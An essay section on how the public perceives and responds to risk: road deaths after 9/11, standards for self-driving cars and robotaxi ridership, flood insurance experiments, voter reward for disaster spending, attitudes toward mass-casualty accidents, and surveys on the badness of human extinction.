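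Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, attribute 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in all. Their model controls for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. An earlier version of the study, covered by The Cornell Daily Sun (2005), put the total at 1,200. Gigerenzer's method gives only about 112 deaths a month for October to December 2001. Both analyses find that road deaths rose, but their monthly estimates differ by a factor of about three.

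Critics dispute even the direction of the effect. Gigerenzer's surplus averages about 125 crashes a month, hardly more than the largest swings in an ordinary year, so his case depends on counts having been high for twelve months in a row. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of his first article on the subject, argues that his design could not test his hypothesis. National totals cannot show that the people who died had given up a flight, and assuming that they had is the ecological fallacy of inferring what individuals did from figures for a whole group.

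The psychologist Alexander Rothman and colleagues proposed another cause, that stress made people near the attacks drive worse, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute. Rothman's team pointed out that American driving had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1970, so the growth in late 2001 was not unusual. They found a significant increase in deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state. Driving per inhabitant had risen by 27 miles a month, compared with the usual 10, and it rose most where people had plenty of highways and cars. Deaths increased in the states where people drove more, whether or not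 those states were near New York.

The reply shows that people probably did drive more, but not why. Blalock told the Cornell paper that people were either afraid to fly or put off by "the security hassles". A traveller who drives to avoid a long airport queue is trading safety for time, as is one who speeds on an interstate, and dread has little to do with it. Those who were afraid were not obviously foolish either, since nobody knew in October 2001 that no more hijackings would follow.

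Fear after an attack affects travel differently in different places. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than the trend predicted and 10.6 per cent more cycling. About 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured in the second half of 2005, while car casualties did not rise. People seem to have switched to whatever transport was available, and some cities had safer alternatives than others.

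### How safe a driverless car has to be

Driverless cars let people use the time they would have spent driving, but take away the control that makes driving feel safe. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about how safe the cars would need to be in return. Respondents saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one. Each person judged either ordinary cars or self-driving ones, so nobody had to say how many times safer self-driving cars should be. The researchers then compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe.

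Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and got a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4.

Taken literally, the same answers would also rule out ordinary cars. Half of the Koreans would accept conventional traffic only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the actual figure was 8.5. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the rate that half of respondents would accept. These people live with that traffic every day, so the absolute standards don't predict their behaviour. The ratio may be more useful if both groups exaggerated to about the same degree.

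Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving ride less acceptable, and lower trust in the machine explained the difference, while fear did not. This counts slightly against the theory that quick feelings drive judgements of risk. Distrust, unlike fear, may respond to evidence.

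Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a nationally representative US sample how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 per cent would ride in one that was 10 per cent safer. The typical respondent also believed that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highest demanded the most safety from the car. People who were asked about a human taxi driver instead also set demanding standards, though they were more willing to ride at the higher levels of safety. Much of the apparent prejudice against machines therefore comes from people's high opinion of their own driving. If so, telling people that a car is safer than the average driver will not persuade many of them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor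 for Public Endorsement* (2026) adds that researchers mostly ask how risky people find the machines and seldom ask about the human drivers around them.

### What riders did

In a 2017 American Automobile Association survey, 78 per cent of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 19 per cent trusted the technology (Dizikes, 2017, *3 Questions*). Nine years later, the cars are an ordinary service in parts of the country. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California had 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert,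 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Ridership tells us little about whether most people have lost their fear of driverless cars. California has about 39 million residents, so 357,000 rides a week is less than one for every 100 of them. The 19 per cent who already trusted the technology in 2017 could supply all those passengers several times over, and some passengers ride often. In June Waymo began offering its most frequent customers a $29.99 monthly subscription with priority matching (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). The surveys failed to predict how attractive the service would be to the minority who use it, partly because they asked only about safety and not about price, waiting time or the pleasure of having no driver.

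Riding in driverless cars also doesn't show that people have lowered their safety standards, because the cars may meet them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the difficulty of comparing driverless and human crash rates on equal terms. The comparison is hardest for deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 1.2 billion miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was four times as safe, and 1.5 billion to show that it was five times as safe. Injuries are much more common, so evidence about them arrives far sooner. A passenger who insists on a fivefold reduction in the risk of death has to rely on injury data, the company's word, or the experience of friends who have ridden safely.

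Ridership is also a poor measure of whether people accept driverless cars on their streets. Pedestrians who would never ride in one still have to cross the road in front of them, and because they aren't customers, they can't object by withholding their business. They have to object through regulators or elections. Objections may also be about something other than crashes. For example, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported that ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived.

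## Insurance and disaster preparedness: paying in advance for rare losses

Homeowners beside a river can choose whether to insure against the cost of a flood, so researchers can see who pays for protection against a small chance of a large loss. Economists usually assume that people are risk averse, meaning that they would rather lose a small sum for certain than gamble on a large loss with the same expected cost. Such people should be willing to pay somewhat more than the expected loss for insurance, and should want it most against rare, ruinous losses.

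### Flood insurance at a discount

The US government began selling subsidised flood insurance in 1969, but few people bought it. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) reports that fewer than 3,000 of the country's 21,000 flood-prone communities joined the programme in its first four years, and that fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought a policy voluntarily. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies in force when a flood did $163 million of damage there in June 1972. Congress responded in 1973 by making insurance a condition of federally backed mortgages in flood zones. By July 1977 there were just over a million residential policies.

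Researchers interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and about 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California, half of them insured, to find out why people had not bought insurance. Earthquake insurance cost about $2 a year per $1,000 of cover, yet fewer than 3 per cent of California's homeowners had it, according to Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*. Most of the uninsured did not know that they could buy a policy, and many of those who guessed the price guessed too high. Some uninsured homeowners put the chance of a disaster in the coming year at one in ten, while some insured homeowners put it at one in 100,000. Most of the uninsured expected no federal aid, even if they expected heavy damage.

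People were more likely to have insurance if they had been through a disaster or knew someone with a policy. One San Francisco man learned during his interview that the friend sitting beside him had bought earthquake insurance years before, and said he would have to look into it.

This looks more like not deciding at all than like choosing to bear the risk. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) explain how that can be reasonable. Finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so a household that expects it to be very small may not bother to look.

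### Urns and farms

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell people the odds. Slovic and the other psychologists on Kunreuther's team asked volunteers in Oregon to imagine drawing one ball from each of six urns. In the first urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing a blue ball meant losing 1,000 points. In the last, 1 ball in 4 was blue, and the loss was 4 points. The expected loss from each urn was one point, and so was the insurance premium.

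In the urn experiment reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), about 20 per cent of the 109 participants insured against a rare loss of 1,000 points, while over 80 per cent insured against a likely loss of 4. The preference for insuring against the likely loss held when Slovic and his colleagues changed the order of the urns, raised or lowered the premium, or put the questions to members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses.

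Players had nothing to lose in the urn game, so the team also built a more realistic one. Each player ran a 240-acre farm on a computer for 15 simulated years, choosing crops, fertiliser and insurance. The farm made about $6,000 a year, and insurance against each of five unnamed hazards cost $500. The worst hazard had a 1-in-500 chance of striking in a given year and would wipe out the farm, while the mildest had a 1-in-4 chance and would cause a $1,980 loss. In the first year, players were much more willing to insure against the $1,980 loss than against losing the farm. Practice weakened this pattern, and by the last year 15 of the 30 players bought all five policies, up from five in the first year. A second group, whose pay depended on how well their farms did, behaved in much the same way.

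Slovic's team suggested that people ignore any loss whose probability falls below some personal threshold, and many participants said they did this when asked. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, call this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they guarded against every remote danger. People also seemed to treat insurance as an investment that should pay something back. Only 11 of 35 participants would pay 8 points for a policy covering eight urns, but 22 would pay 12 points for one that refunded the premium if they had no losses. Protection against a rare disaster is a bad investment by this standard, because nearly everyone who pays for it sees nothing in return.

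Other researchers have had trouble repeating the urn result. Michael Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000), reviews two earlier retests. One found the opposite preference, and the other found no clear preference when it grouped the questions as Slovic had. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but described them as losses per thousand cases instead of coloured balls and used money instead of points.

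| Chance of loss | Share insuring in Oregon | Share insuring in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 20% | 60% |
| 1 in 4 | over 80% | 28% |

Theil concludes that the original preference was an artefact of the way Slovic's team presented the choices. That is probably too strong. The Oregon urn group was the only one in his comparison that played for points, so he cannot separate the effect of points from that experiment's other peculiarities. The farm game also used dollars and still produced the same preference at first. But in later experiments where people could lose money they had earned, they too bought more insurance against the rarer losses. It is therefore doubtful that people generally prefer to insure against small, likely losses. The experiments do establish that the wording of a question about a rare loss can triple the share of people willing to pay.

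### Two kinds of bidder

A yes-or-no question at a fixed price shows only how many people would pay at least that much. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid for insurance against a real loss of $4, with probabilities from 1 in 100 to 9 in 10. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at the lowest probability, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1 in 100, and it persisted over 50 rounds.

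An average conceals this kind of split. Suppose ten people each face a 1-in-100 chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. If eight of them bid nothing for insurance and two bid $2 each, the average bid is exactly 40 cents, and a researcher who looked only at the average would think the group had judged the risk perfectly, though nobody in it had. The split matters for politics because each person's vote counts equally, however much that person would pay for protection. The two worried people would buy insurance at 50 cents, but a proposal to charge all ten people 50 cents for protection would lose by eight votes to two.

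*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar split in an experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for protection, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more, so people seem to dismiss a small risk more easily when they know its probability.

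The split may also help explain why the Oregon and Vienna results differed. If people either dismiss a rare risk or worry about it a good deal, a change of wording could move many of them from one group to the other, whereas it would barely affect people who weighed the odds carefully.

### After the flood

Disasters can also move people from one group to the other. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance policies in communities across the United States. In the year after a large flood, the number of policies in flooded communities rose by about 9 per cent. The increase then shrank steadily and was gone after about nine years. In communities that had not flooded but watched the same local television stations, the number of policies rose by about a third as much.

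The increase is modest. A town with 100 policies before the flood would have about 109 a year later. The decline is harder to justify, because the risk of flooding does not fall as people forget the last flood. Gallagher found that the data fit a model in which residents learn from recent floods but give little weight to older ones, because they either forget them or never knew of them. People who move to a town after a flood may well not hear of it.

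People get little feedback from rare disasters, and that feedback can mislead them. A homeowner in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement in 1971. He told Kunreuther's interviewers that he had decided he could tolerate this and that the water would probably never rise higher. A flood severely damaged his property the following year, and he decided only then that he needed insurance.

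In the farm game, where players knew that the odds never changed, an uninsured loss hardly affected what they bought next. Some players even cancelled a policy just after the hazard struck, apparently because they thought it would not strike again soon. But in an online experiment with simulated hurricanes, *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* found that a sizeable number of uninsured participants bought insurance after a loss, although they too knew that the odds were constant. The loss gave these participants no new information, so they were responding to the loss itself.

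Most people who suffer a flood in the United States still have no flood insurance. The federal programme had about 4.7 million policies in 2024, far more than in the 1970s but equal to only about 3 per cent of the country's homes. Many of the other homes face little danger, so the share of flood victims who are insured is more informative. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, cite a government estimate that 17 per cent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

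One way to interest people in a rare risk is to describe it over a longer period. A flood with a 1-in-100 chance each year has a 22 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years, which sounds much more worth insuring against. Slovic's team tested a version of this by having people insure against five draws at once. The share buying insurance rose from 58 to 94 per cent when five draws raised the chance of a loss from 5 to 23 per cent, but hardly changed when the chance rose only from 1 to 5 per cent. This suggests the method may not work well for catastrophes, since a yearly risk of one in a million is still only about 1 in 20,000 over 50 years, far smaller than the risk that most of the Oregon participants ignored.

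More people may buy protection against a rare loss if it is sold together with something they already want. When the team offered insurance against a 1-in-1,000 loss on its own, 24 per cent bought it. When they combined it with insurance against a small, likely loss, 51 per cent bought the package, though it cost three times as much.

### What voters reward

A household without insurance bears much of the cost of a disaster itself, but levees, drainage and warning systems need public money. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied whether American voters reward presidents for spending it. They compared each county's presidential election results with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but had no detectable gain from preparedness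 spending.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. This is an average over past projects, so the next dollar might prevent less, but even a fifth of that return would be $3 of damage prevented for each dollar spent. Yet voters reward presidents for relief spending after a disaster and not for spending on preparedness.

The finding about votes does not rule out a small electoral reward for preparedness, which would be hard to detect because governments spend much less on it than on relief. Voters may also have a better reason than short-sightedness for not rewarding preparedness. Anyone can see that a flooded town needs money, but few people can tell whether a new levee was necessary or a favour to a contractor. If the levee works, they may never find out that it was needed.

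Evidence from Germany supports the claim that voters reward disaster relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) that the government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the ruling party's vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points in the following month's election. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005 and none in 2009, a decline much like the one in American homeowners' interest in insurance.

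Pandemic preparedness remained short of funding even after almost everyone on earth had lived through COVID-19. The US Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the response. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion, about 1.4 per cent of that sum, over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded the plan as proposed. Internationally, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, started with less than $2 billion in pledges.

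These sums are consistent with Healy and Malhotra's account but are not a test of it, because legislators made the decisions amid inflation and bitter disputes about the pandemic, and a bill can fail even if most voters like it. The episode does show that a catastrophe on that scale does not by itself guarantee money for preventing the next one.

### From floods to technology

Nearly all of this evidence concerns natural hazards or invented games, and people do not treat every remote danger as they treat floods. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, point out that people living below great dams generally show little concern about experts' warnings, while some people oppose liquefied gas terminals that experts call safe. People may also worry more about a new technology because nobody knows the odds. Flood insurers have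 long records, but the experiment with vague probabilities suggests that people pay more when such records are missing. Low demand for flood insurance is therefore weak evidence that the public would ignore a small risk from a technology.

Unlike regulation, flood insurance pays one household after the flood has happened, and the household can buy it without persuading anyone else. Insurance does nothing for people killed in a disaster. Lowering the chance of a technological catastrophe requires a rule that applies to everyone. People may vote for such protection even if they would not buy it themselves, as with California's eggs.

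In his foreword to the book by Kunreuther and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether public decisions should give little weight to rare events if people give them little weight in their own lives. He had the safety of nuclear power in mind. The answer depends on why people neglect such events. If they understand the risk and do not mind it, a government that spends heavily to remove it is overruling them. But most homeowners in the survey had not looked into the risk, and Kunreuther and Pauly's explanation is that doing so was not worth the trouble for one household. A government can find out the odds once for everyone, at a trivial cost per person, so it does not have the same reason to ignore them.

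## Many deaths at once: experiments on mass accidents and extinction

A government that knows the odds of a disaster still has to decide whether a hundred deaths in one accident are worse than a hundred deaths in separate ones. Officials have often assumed that the public considers the single accident worse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, cite a 1975 statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that people seem to accept far more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Researchers have since asked people to choose between the two, and in most experiments people did not choose as the Commission expected.

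### One certain death, or a small chance of a hundred

Suppose a safety agency has two plans for a town. Under the first, exactly one resident will die, though nobody knows who. Under the second, there is a 1-in-100 chance that 100 residents will die together, and otherwise nobody will. Each plan has one expected death. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the first plan, and a neutral person has no preference. Rheinberger and Treich call someone who prefers the second "catastrophe accepting". More generally, they define one risk as more catastrophic than another with the same expected deaths if its possible death tolls are more spread out.

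Researchers often quantify these attitudes by assuming that the badness of an accident grows with the death toll raised to some power.

| Power | How bad 100 deaths at once are, in single deaths | Badness of a 1-in-100 chance of them | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 251 | 2.5 | One certain death |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.84 | 48 | 0.48 | The gamble |

Either preference can be sensible. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft available, one of which is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them die and a three-in-four chance that nobody does. Schelling thought they should fly together, because that nearly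 eliminates the chance of bereavement.

### Sharing risk fairly

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a wish to avoid large death tolls conflicts with a wish to share risk equally. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, the toll is always one. If they share the risk equally, each with a separate one-in-two chance of dying, the expected toll is still one, but there is a one-in-four chance that both die.

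The same is true of larger groups. When people's risks are independent, the variance of the death toll is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over everyone, where *p* is each person's chance of dying. For a given number of expected deaths, this sum is largest when everybody has the same *p*. The argument depends on independence. If a coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has an equal chance and the toll is always one. In a reactor accident or an epidemic, people's risks are linked, so Keeney's result does not directly apply.

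Early experiments on this conflict gave inconsistent results. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group of 100 and an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for every member, which gives a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. One hundred people chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

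Keller and Sarin also asked people to imagine 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect everyone fully. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent chance and the southerners with 15 per cent. Expected deaths are 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, since equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the difference in variability is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96. The respondents' choices almost perfectly matched their judgements of which option was fairer. They were choosing fairness, so the experiment is little guide to how they regard large accidents.

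### The London Underground

London Underground commissioned a more direct test after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. The economists Jones-Lee and Loomes published the results in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), and Jones-Lee and Spackman later reworked them in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (2013). The researchers expected about half of future deaths on the Underground to come from accidents that killed ten or more people, so a premium for preventing such accidents would have changed the company's budget considerably. In 1994 they questioned 30 small groups of people who used both the Underground and cars.

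Only 20 per cent of the 222 people who answered agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 13 per cent were neutral and 67 per cent disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report the 67 per cent as people who thought separate accidents were worse, but someone who finds the two equally bad would also disagree.

The next question separated those two views. The company could spend a fixed sum on preventing 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, either in large accidents or in small ones. Of those asked, 23 per cent preferred preventing the large accidents, 46 per cent preferred preventing the small ones, and 31 per cent thought the schemes equally good. Those with a preference then said how many deaths the two schemes would have to prevent to be equally good. By the original calculation, preventing a death in a large accident was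 worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident.

The team later decided it had averaged these answers badly. If half of a group values A twice as much as B and the other half values B twice as much as A, the average ratio of A to B is 1.25, and so is the average ratio of B to A, even though the group is evenly split. A method that avoids this problem lowers the figure from 0.98 to 0.79.

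These people clearly did not demand a premium for preventing disasters, but 0.79 reflects more than how they felt about deaths. In discussion, some also doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, because each has its own unpredictable cause. British Rail had meanwhile consulted people with long experience of safety decisions and came to a very different conclusion. Where a risk threatened many people who had little control over it, the railway valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for roads.

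The railway's rule combined the number of people at risk with their lack of control. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, argues for keeping these apart. A thousand people might each run an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, as drivers do, or they might share a 1-in-1,000 chance that one event kills them all. Someone who prefers the independent risks may dislike large death tolls, or may dislike having something they cannot influence decide their fate along with everyone else's. Jones-Lee and Loomes found support only for the second kind of motive. They concluded that Underground safety deserved a premium over road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and that large accidents added nothing to this premium. Under the revised method, the premium for small accidents fell from 51 to 16 per cent.

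### Nineteen results

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results on choices about lives, published between 1981 and 2012. People were catastrophe accepting in 13 of them and catastrophe averse in three, and the other three were mixed.

| Who answered | What they compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred students | Fewer single-death accidents, or fewer accidents that kill 300 | Over 70% chose fewer single-death accidents |
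| Swedish public | Frequent single-death traffic accidents, or rare large ones | To prevent the single-death accidents |
| Swedish public administrators | The same | About 40% for each, with 20% indifferent |
| 22 senior French administrators | Accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 | Strong aversion to the larger accidents |
| Participants in a survey on energy | Nuclear accidents of varying size and probability | Aversion to the larger accidents |
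| Participants in a survey on road safety | Road accidents of varying size and frequency | Mild acceptance (a power of 0.84) |

Only three results show an aversion to many deaths at once, and each is unusual in some way. Keller and Sarin failed to reproduce one of them. Another comes from 22 officials who were responsible for local safety and might have expected blame for a disaster. The third concerns nuclear power, which people dread for other reasons. Since the aversion appears for reactors but not for roads, it probably has more to do with the technology than with the number of deaths.

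Wording can also reverse the result. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people are certain to die. The other offers a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. When the description mentioned only deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. When it mentioned only lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome. When the political scientist James Druckman later described the outcomes both ways at once, 43 per cent chose the certain outcome, so a small majority still preferred the gamble.

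Ideas about blame may also have influenced the answers. Participants in the road study explained afterwards that they would hold the authorities accountable for a series of small accidents, but saw a rare large one as random. The Underground passengers similarly doubted that anyone could prevent disasters.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and they asked people to act as planners who could ignore costs, an unfamiliar role. Most also involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans, about two-thirds of the population, would be much worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. People might agree with him and still consider a train crash no worse than the same number of separate deaths, because a country can recover from a crash. The experiments do weaken the argument that ordinary safety rules should include a catastrophe premium because the public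 wants one. Several European countries limit how often accidents of each size may happen. Such a limit includes a catastrophe premium if it requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be more than ten times as rare.

### Accidents as signals

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no formula based on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. People learn little new about coaches from a crash on an icy road, but they may learn from a fault in a new kind of plant that the whole technology is more dangerous than they had believed, and so react strongly even if nobody dies.

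A hypothetical country has 100 such plants. Engineers put the chance of a major accident at 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and an accident would kill 1,000 people, so expected deaths are 10 a year. Then a serious fault occurs at one plant without hurting anyone, and the public concludes that the true chance is closer to 1 in 1,000. By that estimate, expected deaths are 100 a year, so people who give every death the same weight now have reason to demand much stricter regulation.

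This would explain why the public can react strongly to accidents despite the experimental results. Researchers usually tell participants the exact odds, so participants learn nothing about the risk from an imaginary accident. Outside the laboratory, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought the risk much higher, and much less acceptable, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Their plant had not changed, but they had new evidence about reactors, or at least a vivid reminder of the danger.

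How much people should revise their risk estimates after an accident depends on how good the estimates were. One accident should hardly change anyone's view of car travel, which has a long record, but it could reasonably change their view of a technology with almost no record.

### Insensitivity to scale

Another possible reason respondents do not put extra weight on large accidents is that they barely register differences between large numbers. Insensitivity to scale means that people's concern, or their willingness to pay, grows much less than the harm or benefit does.

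Jones-Lee and Spackman describe a 1982 British survey in which interviewers told a nationally representative sample that the average risk of dying in a road accident was 10 in 100,000 a year. They asked people how much they would pay for a car safety feature that lowered their own risk by 2 in 100,000, and for one that lowered it by 5 in 100,000. The survey produced 1,103 usable questionnaires.

| Reduction in yearly risk | Average payment implied by the answers | Implied value of preventing one death |
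|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | About £44 | £2.21 million |
| 5 in 100,000 | About £60 | £1.21 million |

The second feature was two and a half times as effective, but people would pay only about 37 per cent more for it. Excluding those who would pay nothing, over a third of the sample offered the same amount for both. Tight budgets can hardly explain this, since the sums were small. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the value of a statistical life, because that value nearly halved when the interviewer asked about a larger improvement.

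That survey varied the size of a personal risk, but people respond to death tolls in a similar way. Rheinberger and Treich describe research by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people responded less to the number of lives a programme would save when more lives were at risk. Fetherstonhaugh's team called this psychophysical numbing, comparing it to how a candle seems dimmer in a bright room. The power of 0.84 from the road study fits this pattern, since it means that an accident with ten times the deaths is judged only about seven times as bad.

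Numbing makes the 13 results harder to interpret. Some people may have considered 300 deaths in one accident and judged them no worse than 300 separate deaths. Others may have felt much the same about 300 deaths as about 100. A regulator has reason to respect the first attitude, but the second seems more like a difficulty in imagining so many deaths.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because humanity could recover from the first but would lose its whole future in the second.

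Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, which makes recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Someone who only counts deaths should choose the first, which is four times as large. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

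The researchers randomly assigned the main study's 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. They repeated the study with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
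| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.*

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to turn attention away from the victims' immediate suffering. Both raised the share of people in Britain who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the United States. The last version described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80 per cent of its people. Like the reminder, it drew attention to the future, but it also made that future attractive. In a separate group of 71 people who considered reducing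 extinction risk the most important cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people neglect the long run unless reminded of it, and might agree with Parfit if they reflected more. As evidence, they note that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But participants who got the reminder also read that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members. Without the reminder, someone who doubted this could care a great deal about the distant future and still find the first difference greater. Asking people to "remember to consider" long-term consequences also hints that the researchers think those consequences matter.

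The majority may not be making a mistake. Parfit's view assumes that it is a great moral loss if people who would otherwise have lived never exist. When the team asked 183 other Americans whether the world becomes better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive can understand what extinction means and still consider it only somewhat worse than the death of 80 per cent of humanity.

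### Extinction against other priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. They did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of respondents said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of the Americans in the 2019 research. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 per cent. Taken literally, a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths.

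Few people seem to take their estimates that way. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In a separate sample of 185 Americans, the median respondent said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's highest priority.

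How the question is asked matters here too. Of the same 185 people, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71 per cent said the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate before reducing it should take that priority, which implies that it should not be the highest priority now. At least a third must have given both answers, which is easy to do because agreeing that extinction matters most doesn't require giving up another priority.

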